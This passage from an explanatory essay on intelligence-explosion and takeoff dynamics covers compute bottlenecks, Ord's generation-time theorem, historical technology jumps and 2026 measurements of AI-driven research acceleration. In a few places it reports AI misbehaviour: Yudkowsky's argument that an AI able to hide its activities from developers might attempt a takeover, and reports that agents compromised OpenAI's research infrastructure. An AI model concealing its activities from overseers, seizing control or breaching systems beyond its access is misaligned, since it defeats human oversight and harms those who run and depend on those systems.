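Much depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. If researchers could learn as much from a model a thousandth of the size, the same chips would support a thousand times as many experiments. Developers already extrapolate from very small models in some cases. But Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and test. A one-time switch to smaller experiments would also only raise the ceiling that computing power sets on research, and AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating to remove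 it.

More efficient software does not necessarily speed up AI research. If it halves the computing power an experiment needs, a company can run twice as many experiments of the same size. But the company will probably also use the software to train a more powerful model, and if experiments have to grow in proportion to that model, the company can run only as many as before.

A ceiling can still be high. Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, works out the consequences of a standard formula with an elasticity of about 0.83. If labour and computing have equal weight, an unlimited supply of perfect researchers would speed up software progress by

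*0.5^(−5) = 32*

times. Davidson gives the figure as about 30. At that speed, a year of progress takes about 12 days. The loop would not accelerate forever, and diminishing returns would eventually slow it, but compressing a year into 12 days fits Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion if it lasts long enough. The bottleneck is therefore a stronger objection to unlimited acceleration than to a large burst of progress.

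Ho and Whitfill suggest experiments that would resolve more than further statistical analysis could. AI companies could randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare how much each group discovers. They could also test how many improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. However, a test at the largest scale would need as much computing power as training a leading model, so few organizations could run one.

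### Data and the tasks left to people

Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for an AI that surpasses them. Training on tasks that a computer can mark could largely avoid this problem in AI research, but training in biology would often depend on slower and more expensive tests. A shortage of data might therefore limit the loop's gains to fewer fields without stopping it.

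AI could also improve the data. It can check examples for mistakes, remove bad ones and write more varied problems. Ho and Whitfill say that nobody knows how much past progress came from better data rather than better algorithms, and they propose another experiment to find out.

Tasks that AI cannot do limit the speed-up in a different way. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an older essay, treats automating half of the tasks in AI research as loosely equivalent to doubling the staff, and automating 90% as equivalent to having ten times the staff. Tadepalli's formula gives the same limits of two and ten if more work on one task can't make up at all for less work on another. His preferred assumption gives limits of six and 370. How well work on one task can replace work on another is poorly known, and it changes the possible speed-up by a factor of up to 37 for the same degree of automation.

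Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, studied a model in which research in each sector of the economy raises the productivity of research in others, and higher output pays for more research. They found that tasks that resist automation do not prevent explosive growth if the automation of other tasks advances fast enough. In one simulation, AI takes over all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. (As with the 19 months above, this means that the model breaks down before then.)

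The result shows that a few remaining human tasks need not stop the loop, but it doesn't show how quickly those tasks will be automated. Chan and colleagues point out that there are no data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they will slow down the rest. The simulation also includes growth in hardware and in the whole economy, so it is weak evidence about software alone. The change it describes also takes six years rather than a night.

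Forethought's analysis of chips suggests that this is a general pattern. Forethought roughly estimates that the software loop has even odds of accelerating by itself, if nothing like regulation or war gets in the way. The odds rise to about 75% for a loop in which AI also designs better chips, and to about 90% for one in which robots also build the chip factories. But new chip designs take many months to reach a data centre and new factories take years, so the loop most likely to produce an explosion would also be the slowest to start.

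### Why cheaper AI and more capable AI are both necessary

The equation has a single number for software quality, so it treats making AI cheaper to run and making it more capable as the same kind of progress. Tadepalli argued in October 2026 that the two are different and that a lasting explosion driven by software needs both. His example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The usual equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and it is just as implausible that enough copies of a weak AI would.

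In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. If people still had to decide which experiments are worth running, making AI a thousand times more efficient would soon stop helping. Suppose instead that a company's chips can run 1,000 AI researchers, and that a new model can do nearly every task but needs just as much computing power. The company can still run only 1,000 of them, and they now have more kinds of work to do. Since the work keeps getting harder, a workforce of fixed size eventually makes slower progress.

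Each kind of progress therefore has its own *r*, and both have to be above 1. To estimate *r* for efficiency, Tadepalli compared how fast the computing power needed for a fixed result fell with how fast research staff grew. Efficiency rose by a factor of about 2.5 a year and staff by about 2.4, which gives an *r* of 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli used METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half of the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He combined this with the lengths of METR's 96 tasks and estimated that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do. If people did half of the work, for instance, one doubling would reduce their share to 20% and another to 8%. After removing the gains from additional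 computing power, he got an *r* of 3.45 for capability.

Both figures are above 1, but the efficiency figure is only barely above it. When Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values for the inputs, both conditions held in 49%. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. The opposite happened in 7%, and neither condition held in the remaining 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain and are based on past data. The more reliable finding is that efficiency is probably the weaker of the two, as it was in 80% of the simulations.

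The result therefore depends heavily on the rate of efficiency growth, which nobody knows well. Tadepalli's estimate of it pools four sources. Using only the source based on the prices of running open models would make the *r* for efficiency about 1.36, which implies acceleration. Using only the improvements that don't depend on the size of the training run would make it about 0.1, which implies a rapid fizzle. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

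His definitions also differ from everyday ones. An AI that became far better than any person at choosing research directions would count as more efficient at that task, not more capable, because people can already do it. The model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement. It also assumes that people will always do at least a small share of the work, so it can't describe the fully automated research in Chan and colleagues' example.

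Tadepalli counts the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power for their experiments. This is the most important omission, and it probably makes an explosion look more likely than it is. If Whitfill and Wu's less optimistic estimate is right, AI could become cheap and capable enough to meet both of Tadepalli's conditions, but its progress would still slow while the researchers waited for chips.

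## Toby Ord's analysis and whether a jump could happen overnight

Even if automated researchers had all the chips they wanted, they would still have to wait for each better model to be trained, which can take three months. In the equation behind Chan and colleagues' example, however, every small improvement takes effect immediately, which is partly why the equation reaches infinity after about 19 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works out how the result changes when improvements arrive in steps.

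### Smooth growth and growth in steps

Economists' models of the feedback loop often reduce to

*dA/dt = k × A^p*

where *A* is the quality of the AI and *k* is a constant. If *p* is 1, *A* grows exponentially. If *p* is above 1, *A* rises to infinity by a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. In Chan and colleagues' example, *p* is 1 + *λ* − *β*, or 1.39.

The equation will stop being accurate before that date, but Ord thinks it could fit well until shortly before then, so it matters which kinds of growth head towards a singularity.

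Ord compares AI research to the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. The sound has to travel to the microphone before the loudspeaker can make it louder. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which is short enough for a smooth equation to describe the rise well, whereas a step in AI research can last months.

Suppose that *A* starts at 1 and grows at a rate of *A*² per year. If improvements take effect continuously, *A* becomes infinite after exactly one year. If researchers can put their improvements to use only once a year, *A* reaches 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 after the first four years, and more than three million after the fifth. That is much faster than exponential growth, but *A* is finite on every date because a finite number of finite increases always gives a finite total.

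Some smooth equations, such as *dA/dt* = *A* × log *A*, also produce growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Only a narrow range of smooth equations does this, and a slight change in the assumptions is enough to leave that range. With steps of a fixed length, all growth that is faster than exponential stays finite.

### Ord's theorem

The generation time is how long one trip round the feedback loop takes, from one AI system to the improved system it helped to build. Ord writes *Tₙ* for the length of the *n*th trip and *ΔAₙ* for the improvement it brings. He proves that *A* becomes infinite by a finite date if and only if

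*T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite*

Generation times have to shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time, and the total improvement has to grow without limit.

The proof has three cases. If only finitely many trips fit in before some date, their total improvement by that date is finite. If infinitely many trips fit in but the improvements add up to a limit, *A* never passes that limit. If infinitely many trips fit in and the improvements add up without limit, *A* passes every finite level before that date.

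Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. If the generations take one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, though slowly, so there is no singularity even if each generation multiplies *A* by an astronomical number. There is a singularity in another of Ord's examples, where the *n*th generation takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, which is barely shorter, and adds only 1/*n* to *A*.

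However, the theorem is about the shape of the growth, not its speed. An overnight jump doesn't require a singularity, since even in the series without one, generations take less than a day after about six and a half years. A singularity also may not come soon, as the series that has one takes about 100 years to reach it.

### Solomonoff's four years

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published a simple model of shrinking generation times in 1985. Computer chips had been doubling in speed at regular intervals. Solomonoff supposed that AI researchers would take over the work of improving chips, and would themselves run on the chips they improved. If the first doubling takes two years, the researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The *n*th doubling takes

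*2 ÷ 2^(n − 1) years*

and all of them together take four years.

The tenth doubling takes about 34 hours and the eleventh about 17, so the eleventh is the first to take less than a day. It starts about 34 hours before the four years are over, when the AI researchers are working 1,024 times as fast as at the start. So, as in Chan and colleagues' example, the jump would not start from human level, but the warning signs would look mild for a long time. After three and a half years the chips are only eight times as fast as at the start, and nearly all the remaining speedup comes in the last six months.

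The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the time per generation doesn't have to halve. It is enough for machine speed to grow with the square of the number of generations, though growth in direct proportion to that number is too slow. In both versions, everything has to speed up along with the researchers, including the construction of chip factories.

### A year of three-month generations

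Now suppose that every generation takes three months, and that four successive models are 2, 4, 8 and 16 times as good as the ones before them. After a year, capability has risen by a factor of

*2 × 4 × 8 × 16 = 1,024*

This growth has no singularity, however long the pattern continues. But the last of the four models raises capability from 64 to 1,024 times the starting level, which accounts for about 94% of the year's gain.

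Doubling times can be misleading here. A 16-fold gain is four doublings, so the average doubling time in the last quarter is about three weeks, down from three months in the first. Someone who tracked only the doubling time would see it fall towards zero and might expect a singularity. Ord recommends also tracking the generation time, which never changes in this case.

Steps thus make an infinite rise harder to achieve, but they can make finite rises more abrupt. If researchers become ten times as productive while training runs stay the same length, they will have far more improvements ready for each new run.

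### How short can a generation get?

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and improving how a model is pretrained takes months. An AI can redesign its scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) in seconds. But such fast loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

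If each AI generation takes some minimum time to develop and brings the same percentage gain, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to speed up at first, as AI takes over more of the research and generations get shorter. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth continues at a steady percentage rate, which might be very high. Eventually it slows as the AI approaches some limit, perhaps because of its design or a lack of training data. That limit could be far below the highest intelligence that physics allows.

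Better software can shorten training runs, but only if companies use it for that. If software became 1,000 times as efficient, a company could repeat a 100-day training run in about two and a half hours, but the new model would be no better than the old one. The company could instead use the whole gain to train a much better model, which would take another 100 days.

*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch*, a rough research note that Forethought released in March 2025, estimates how much retraining would slow an intelligence explosion driven by software. If training runs initially last 100 days, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and more than ten months unless the inputs are very extreme. If the runs initially last 30 days, it takes about twice as long, and usually more than seven months. These estimates assume that companies keep building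 AI roughly as they do now, and an overnight jump would require a way to avoid the delay from retraining.

### A single missing insight

An AI that needs hardly any training would be the quickest way round this obstacle. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack. His evidence is the human brain, whose design has to fit into a small genome but lets people farm, do physics and run companies, none of which our ancestors did on the savannah. He thinks the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is more or less one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million units, and nobody yet knows how it works.

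Byrnes expects that once somebody finds that algorithm, human-level AI will need about the computing power of one gaming graphics card, even for training. That would be a thousandth of what developers used to train language models in 2022. A thousandth of a two-month training run is about an hour and a half, so the training delay that slows down language models would almost disappear.

He also guesses that no more than about 30 person-years of work would separate the first impressive system of this kind from superintelligence. Thirty person-years is roughly 60,000 working hours. If 10,000 AI researchers working at human speed could divide the work perfectly, they would finish in six hours. In practice they couldn't divide it perfectly, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Still, this argument comes closer than any other to giving a mechanism for an overnight jump,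 and it doesn't require the AI to improve itself.

The argument depends on how much we can infer about computers from the brain. The brain shows that an efficient learning algorithm exists, but not that people could write one down in a few pages or that a first, clumsy version would work well. Evolution adjusted brains for hundreds of millions of years before humans appeared, and researchers might have to repeat some of that work. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs with huge commercial value are rare. His examples include the original Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases.

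He also points out that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize. A problem can therefore go unsolved for a long time even if its solution turns out to be simple. An Anthropic mathematician has since proved the hypothesis, in 2026, with an unreleased version of Claude, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The proof is evidence that AI can find ideas that people have missed for more than 150 years. So if AI research lacks one decisive idea, a language model might find it. But then several companies with similar models might find it at about the same time, as happened with VP ≠ VNP.

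A less radical version of the argument concerns a single missing ability. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* illustrates it with self-driving cars. If a car has to be safe in every respect before anyone may use it, it might be far better than people at noticing bicycles by the time it is allowed on the road. Similarly, an AI that lacked only durable memory could be far better than people at other tasks by the time it gained one. AI Impacts replies that people can usually combine a new technology with human workers before it can replace them, so much of the benefit arrives earlier. Companies already get some of that benefit by giving language models written notes in place of a memory.

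### Spare computing power

A new algorithm would have a larger immediate effect if there were already enough chips to run it on a huge scale. Researchers call such a surplus of chips a compute overhang. If Byrnes is right about the graphics card, today's overhang is enormous, because the world's chips could run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* considers it plausible that the overhang for language models is smaller now than it will be later. Companies already use nearly all the chips they can get. A sudden advance in chips or a rush of investment could increase the overhang. So could a law against large training runs, because chip production might continue in the meantime and companies could use all of that capacity once the law ended.

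But a company could take chips that are serving its customers and give them to a new model within hours. This is easier than building anything, and it could put millions of copies of the new model to work almost immediately.

AI Impacts argues that copying can make a jump larger but can't cause one. When someone releases a better audio player, millions of people can install it at once, but most of them already have one that is nearly as good. If a company replaces 20 million copies of an AI researcher with 20 million copies of a slightly better one, the gain is only as large as the difference between the two models. Spare computing power can therefore contribute to a jump only if one of the other routes produces that difference.

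### Improvements without a new training run

An AI could avoid the wait by improving something other than the underlying model. It could rewrite its scaffold, give itself better tools, or learn to use its thinking time better. Developers could also train an existing model a little further, which takes much less time than training a new one. All of these methods work to some extent. OpenAI's o3 scored highly on Chollet's puzzles partly because it used an enormous amount of computation on each one.

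An agent could make many such improvements in a few hours, but their total effect may still be limited. Suppose that an agent redesigns its scaffold once an hour. The first redesign makes it 20% better, the second 10%, the third 5%, and so on. After eight hours it is about 45% better than when it started, and it can never get beyond about 46%. The generation time is short enough, but the total improvement is limited, so the loop fails the other condition of Ord's theorem.

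Nobody knows how quickly the improvements would shrink for an AI much better at research than today's. A sufficiently good AI researcher might learn to edit a model's parameters directly, rather than write better instructions for it. Current methods can change particular facts or habits this way, but they are nowhere near making an ordinary model superhuman. If somebody found a method that could, a large improvement might take hours instead of months. Such a method would also be a missing insight, though a narrower one than Byrnes has in mind.

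### One very large step

The next model could also be far better than the last. But training improves a model gradually, so it passes through every level of ability on the way up, and developers usually save and test intermediate versions. If a model ended three months of training far above its predecessor, it would probably have passed it days or weeks before the end. The saved versions would provide evidence of this, though developers might not look or their tests might miss an important ability.

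Even AlphaZero, which learned chess within hours, was only somewhat better than the best existing program. For a model to be 16 times as good as the best existing one, its developers would have to save up four doublings of improvement before using any of it. Competition discourages this, since a rival could release a model after two doublings and take their customers.

An overnight jump becomes easier to imagine if AI does most of the research. Ord considers a simple case in which progress becomes ten times as fast and then stops accelerating. If developers released a model every six months, each one would contain five years of progress at the old pace. He thinks this could be dangerous even without a singularity, partly because society would lose the chance to learn from systems of intermediate ability. People who first saw the model at its release would see the jump in a single day, but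 the work behind it would have taken months.

### Sudden jumps in past technologies

To learn how often technologies jump, AI Impacts searched the historical record for cases in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020). The researchers collected examples that seemed likely to contain jumps, chose ways to measure progress in each, and worked out how fast progress had been beforehand. They measured each jump by how many years earlier it arrived than that rate would have predicted.

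In their example, a technology stands at 600 units and has been improving by two units a year. Five years later, a new invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress at the earlier rate in five years, so it counts as a jump of 95 years. They recorded every jump of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred "large". They also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough to count the jump as a real departure from it.

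| Technology | What the researchers measured | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Energy released per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| A new superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which any material superconducts | 140 |
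| Chess programs, 1984–2018 | Rating of the best program | None of more than 10 |
| AlexNet, a neural network, 2012 | Errors in recognizing images | None of more than 10 |

Of the 38 trends the researchers examined, 20 contained at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 contained a large one. There were 88 jumps, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and a clear departure from the trend. Ten events caused those 14, as Grace also reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). About 1.4% of new data points in a trend were such jumps.

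Because the researchers chose promising cases, these figures are closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate. Some of the larger jumps may also reflect poor records. AI Impacts warns that the collection probably contains many small errors, and that two apparent jumps of more than a thousand years in early cotton gins could easily come from ignorance of what came before.

Large jumps are rare, and they can be confined to one measure. Nuclear weapons released vastly more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but the researchers found no clear jump in energy per dollar. Similarly, an AI's abilities might jump while it remains too expensive to use widely.

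The lack of a ten-year jump in chess or image recognition offers limited reassurance, because a year of progress brings a much larger improvement in a fast field. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task that AI can complete, doubles about every 131 days. At that pace, ten years of progress would multiply it by about 250 million. An overnight leap from one-hour tasks to one-year tasks would be astonishing, but it would fall far short of a ten-year jump. Smaller jumps have occurred even in chess, including one in 2007 equivalent to a bit over five years of progress.

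How people measure AI also affects what counts as a jump. Ord gives the example of the average time between a system's mistakes. If a system goes from 99% reliable to perfectly reliable, that time rises from a finite number to infinity, although the success rate improves by only one percentage point. He warns that METR's time horizon could likewise become infinite for an AI that completed every task of the kind METR uses but still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning.

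### How slow is a slow takeoff?

The dispute about jumps has changed since Bostrom divided takeoffs into slow, moderate and fast. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AI first, and that this AI would already change the world enormously. He expects a slow takeoff, which he defines as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

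Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, so even the "slow" case is fast. In that case, a doubling follows one that took four times as long. AI Impacts estimates that world output has broken this pattern only once or twice in history. Both possible cases were before 3000 BC, and output figures for that period are very rough.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates how quickly a slow takeoff could happen. Suppose that AI and people do the same kinds of work, and that AI output triples every year. Four years before AI produces as much as people do, it produces only about 1% as much. Over those four years, AI growth alone almost doubles total output, and ordinary growth in what people produce completes the doubling. Total output then doubles again in the next year, as AI output triples. This meets Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, yet AI goes from a negligible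 part of the economy to three quarters of it in five years.

In 2023, Tom Davidson proposed a different measure: the time it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of it. His central estimate was about three years, with clearly superhuman AI less than a year after that, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. He gave a takeoff of less than three months about a 10% chance, but called that number especially unreliable. His model contains no sudden breakthroughs, so even its short takeoffs come from fast but continuous growth.

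Davidson measures what AI could do, whereas Christiano's measure depends on people actually using it. Yudkowsky has objected to measuring takeoff by output. He thinks the economy might grow at its usual pace until the day an AI takes over, because laws and habits delay the use of new technology and an AI preparing a takeover would not wait for them. He also points out that gradual changes in ability can cause sudden changes in behaviour. An AI that could hide 95% of its activities from its developers would have good reason to behave well, but one that could hide everything might attempt a takeover. On this view, people could wake up to a very different world even though no AI had improved much overnight.

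That possibility is harder to dismiss than a sudden leap in intelligence, because it requires no breakthrough. But the AI would have to judge correctly that it was ready, and as with hacking, it would still have to keep control once people noticed.

### Sudden for whom?

A jump can also seem sudden to the public but gradual to the people who build the system. The atomic bomb astonished nearly everyone in August 1945, but thousands of people had spent years making it.

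AI companies have a growing gap of this kind. Mills, who spoke with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. These models do not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field, but the companies have struggled to make them safe enough to release, and employees are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Some of the recent breakthroughs shocked even the companies' own researchers.

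The longer a company holds models back, the larger the jump when it finally releases one. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 131 days inside a company that released nothing for two years, its next public model would have a horizon nearly 50 times as long as the last. The company itself would have seen five or six doublings, perhaps spread over several models.

Holding models back gives safety researchers more time, but it also gives everyone else less warning. Outsiders see occasional signs of progress, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the attack on Hugging Face, both of which came from unreleased models. These show that the internal models are capable, but not how capable they are or how fast they are improving. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't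 make it safe", and that its responsibility also covers training and its own use of models.

A company that used its best models only for AI research could go through much of a takeoff before the public saw any of it. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on tasks a computer can mark. A sharp fall in these times would be an early sign that the wait between models was disappearing. But he cautions that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion, because slow growth at one stage can give way to much faster growth later.

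## What AI companies measured in their own research in 2026

When a company keeps its best models for its own research, outsiders depend on what it chooses to measure and publish. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on how much AI contributes to building new AI. Most of these figures measure how much work AI does. The claim about how suddenly a superintelligent AI could appear depends on how much faster the research goes, which is harder to measure.

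### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, looks at how well coding agents do the research tasks that staff give them. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

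OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report with the same main title, describes how the company measures success. OpenAI groups tasks by the estimated time a person would need, has an AI system judge whether the agent succeeded, and leaves out tasks with unclear outcomes. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so 46% is not the share of all such tasks that AI could do. The rate could rise because researchers learn what agents are good at, or fall because they hand over harder work.

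A success rate also has to pay for the time people spend checking. Suppose that a task takes a researcher three hours, that checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and that the researcher does the task by hand if the agent failed. With a success rate of 46%, the average task takes

*0.5 + (1 − 0.46) × 3 ≈ 2.1 hours*

which is 1.4 times as fast as doing everything by hand. At March's 23%, it would have been only 1.07 times as fast. A researcher who ran several agents at once, or who could use parts of a failed attempt, would save more.

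By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organization. This figure counts all running time, including time that produced nothing useful. Over the previous six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures, because the work that is hardest to automate takes up a growing share of its researchers' time. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, but they had much more computing power.

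On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August, it restricted work on its Astra model because of the model's possible hacking ability. In the workloads OpenAI tracked, the computing power used for Astra fell by 59% in a week, although other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed.

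### Code and research at Anthropic

In May 2026, AI wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The figure counts only lines of code that went into production. When the company's leaders include scripts and experimental code, they put the share at 90% or more. The 80% figure also gives every line the same weight, whether the line fixes a training run or changes the colour of a button.

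At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. In March, it polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, and Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* how the company had worded the question and how long people had spent answering it. METR (2026) raised similar doubts about a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, saying the results provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the sample size and because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

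Tests with a fixed score avoid this problem. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another project, AI agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

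Choosing a research direction is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen the wrong next step, and asked models what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions about 20% of the time.

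### Why a share of the work is not a speed-up

Anthropic has also estimated how much of its research work AI does with only high-level human supervision. The share rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. This comes closer to measuring the automation of research than a count of lines does, but it still isn't a measure of speed. If the 26% took no time at all and the rest of the work went on as before, the whole would go at most

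*1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35*

times as fast. If AI did its part three times as fast as people, the figure would be about 1.2. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because engineers now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

AI's share of a team's work can rise without speeding anything up. If a team has 100 hours of work to do and AI does another 35 hours of tidying that nobody would otherwise have done, AI does 26% of the team's work, but the original 100 hours take just as long. Some of the work AI does at Anthropic is of this kind. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years, so it is unlikely that anyone would have done it. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog considers the fraction of work done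 by AI a relatively useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does.

The 1.35 limit doesn't cover everything AI contributes, because people also use AI in the other 74% of the work. If AI made that part 1.3 times as fast, the whole could be up to 1.76 times as fast. Finding the actual speedup requires measuring the results of the research.

### An outside estimate of the speed-up

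METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They used Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been rising on the index 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

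METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the data, and was 1.4 when it included other developers' models. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to such tests than its competitors' models.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

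The 80% is the most important number here and the hardest to check. Progress can speed up without any feedback loop, as it did after people invented reasoning models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the best scores on its index have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and reasoning models were again the main cause.

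Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to want impressive figures. METR took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models.

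Published data would have given a lower estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that released models alone could suggest a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The unreleased models don't fit that interpretation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought that they had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

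### METR's time horizon

The best-known public measure of progress also comes from METR, which introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks and have AI agents attempt the same ones. They then fit a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time people needed. In simplified form, the curve is

*p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)*

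where *t* is the human time for the task, *b* sets how steeply success falls, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. A task of length *h* gives the agent an even chance.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains, and is always much shorter. If *b* is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 4 hours. It would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks no longer than about ten minutes. An agent with a long 50% horizon can therefore still fail many short tasks, which matters if nobody is checking the work.

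METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew by a factor of 3.3 a year. The more recent doubling time of 131 days gives a factor of nearly 7 a year. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, put it at about 10 a year after METR revised its task set in January 2026. Its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable fraction of spending on computing power and so could no longer grow so much faster than the total.

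AI agents are becoming too capable for METR's time-horizon test to measure well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said that the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. The January revision raised the number of longer tasks from 14 to 31. A few months later, METR estimated that Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, near the upper end of what it could measure. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the time-horizon chart might soon be obsolete. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the growing difficulty of measurement as one of two headline findings in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

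The tasks also come from software engineering, where an agent can often test its own work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people for sharing the chart as if it showed that AI will soon replace a large proportion of office workers. The chart doesn't include tasks like managing a colleague or judging which question is worth a year of research.

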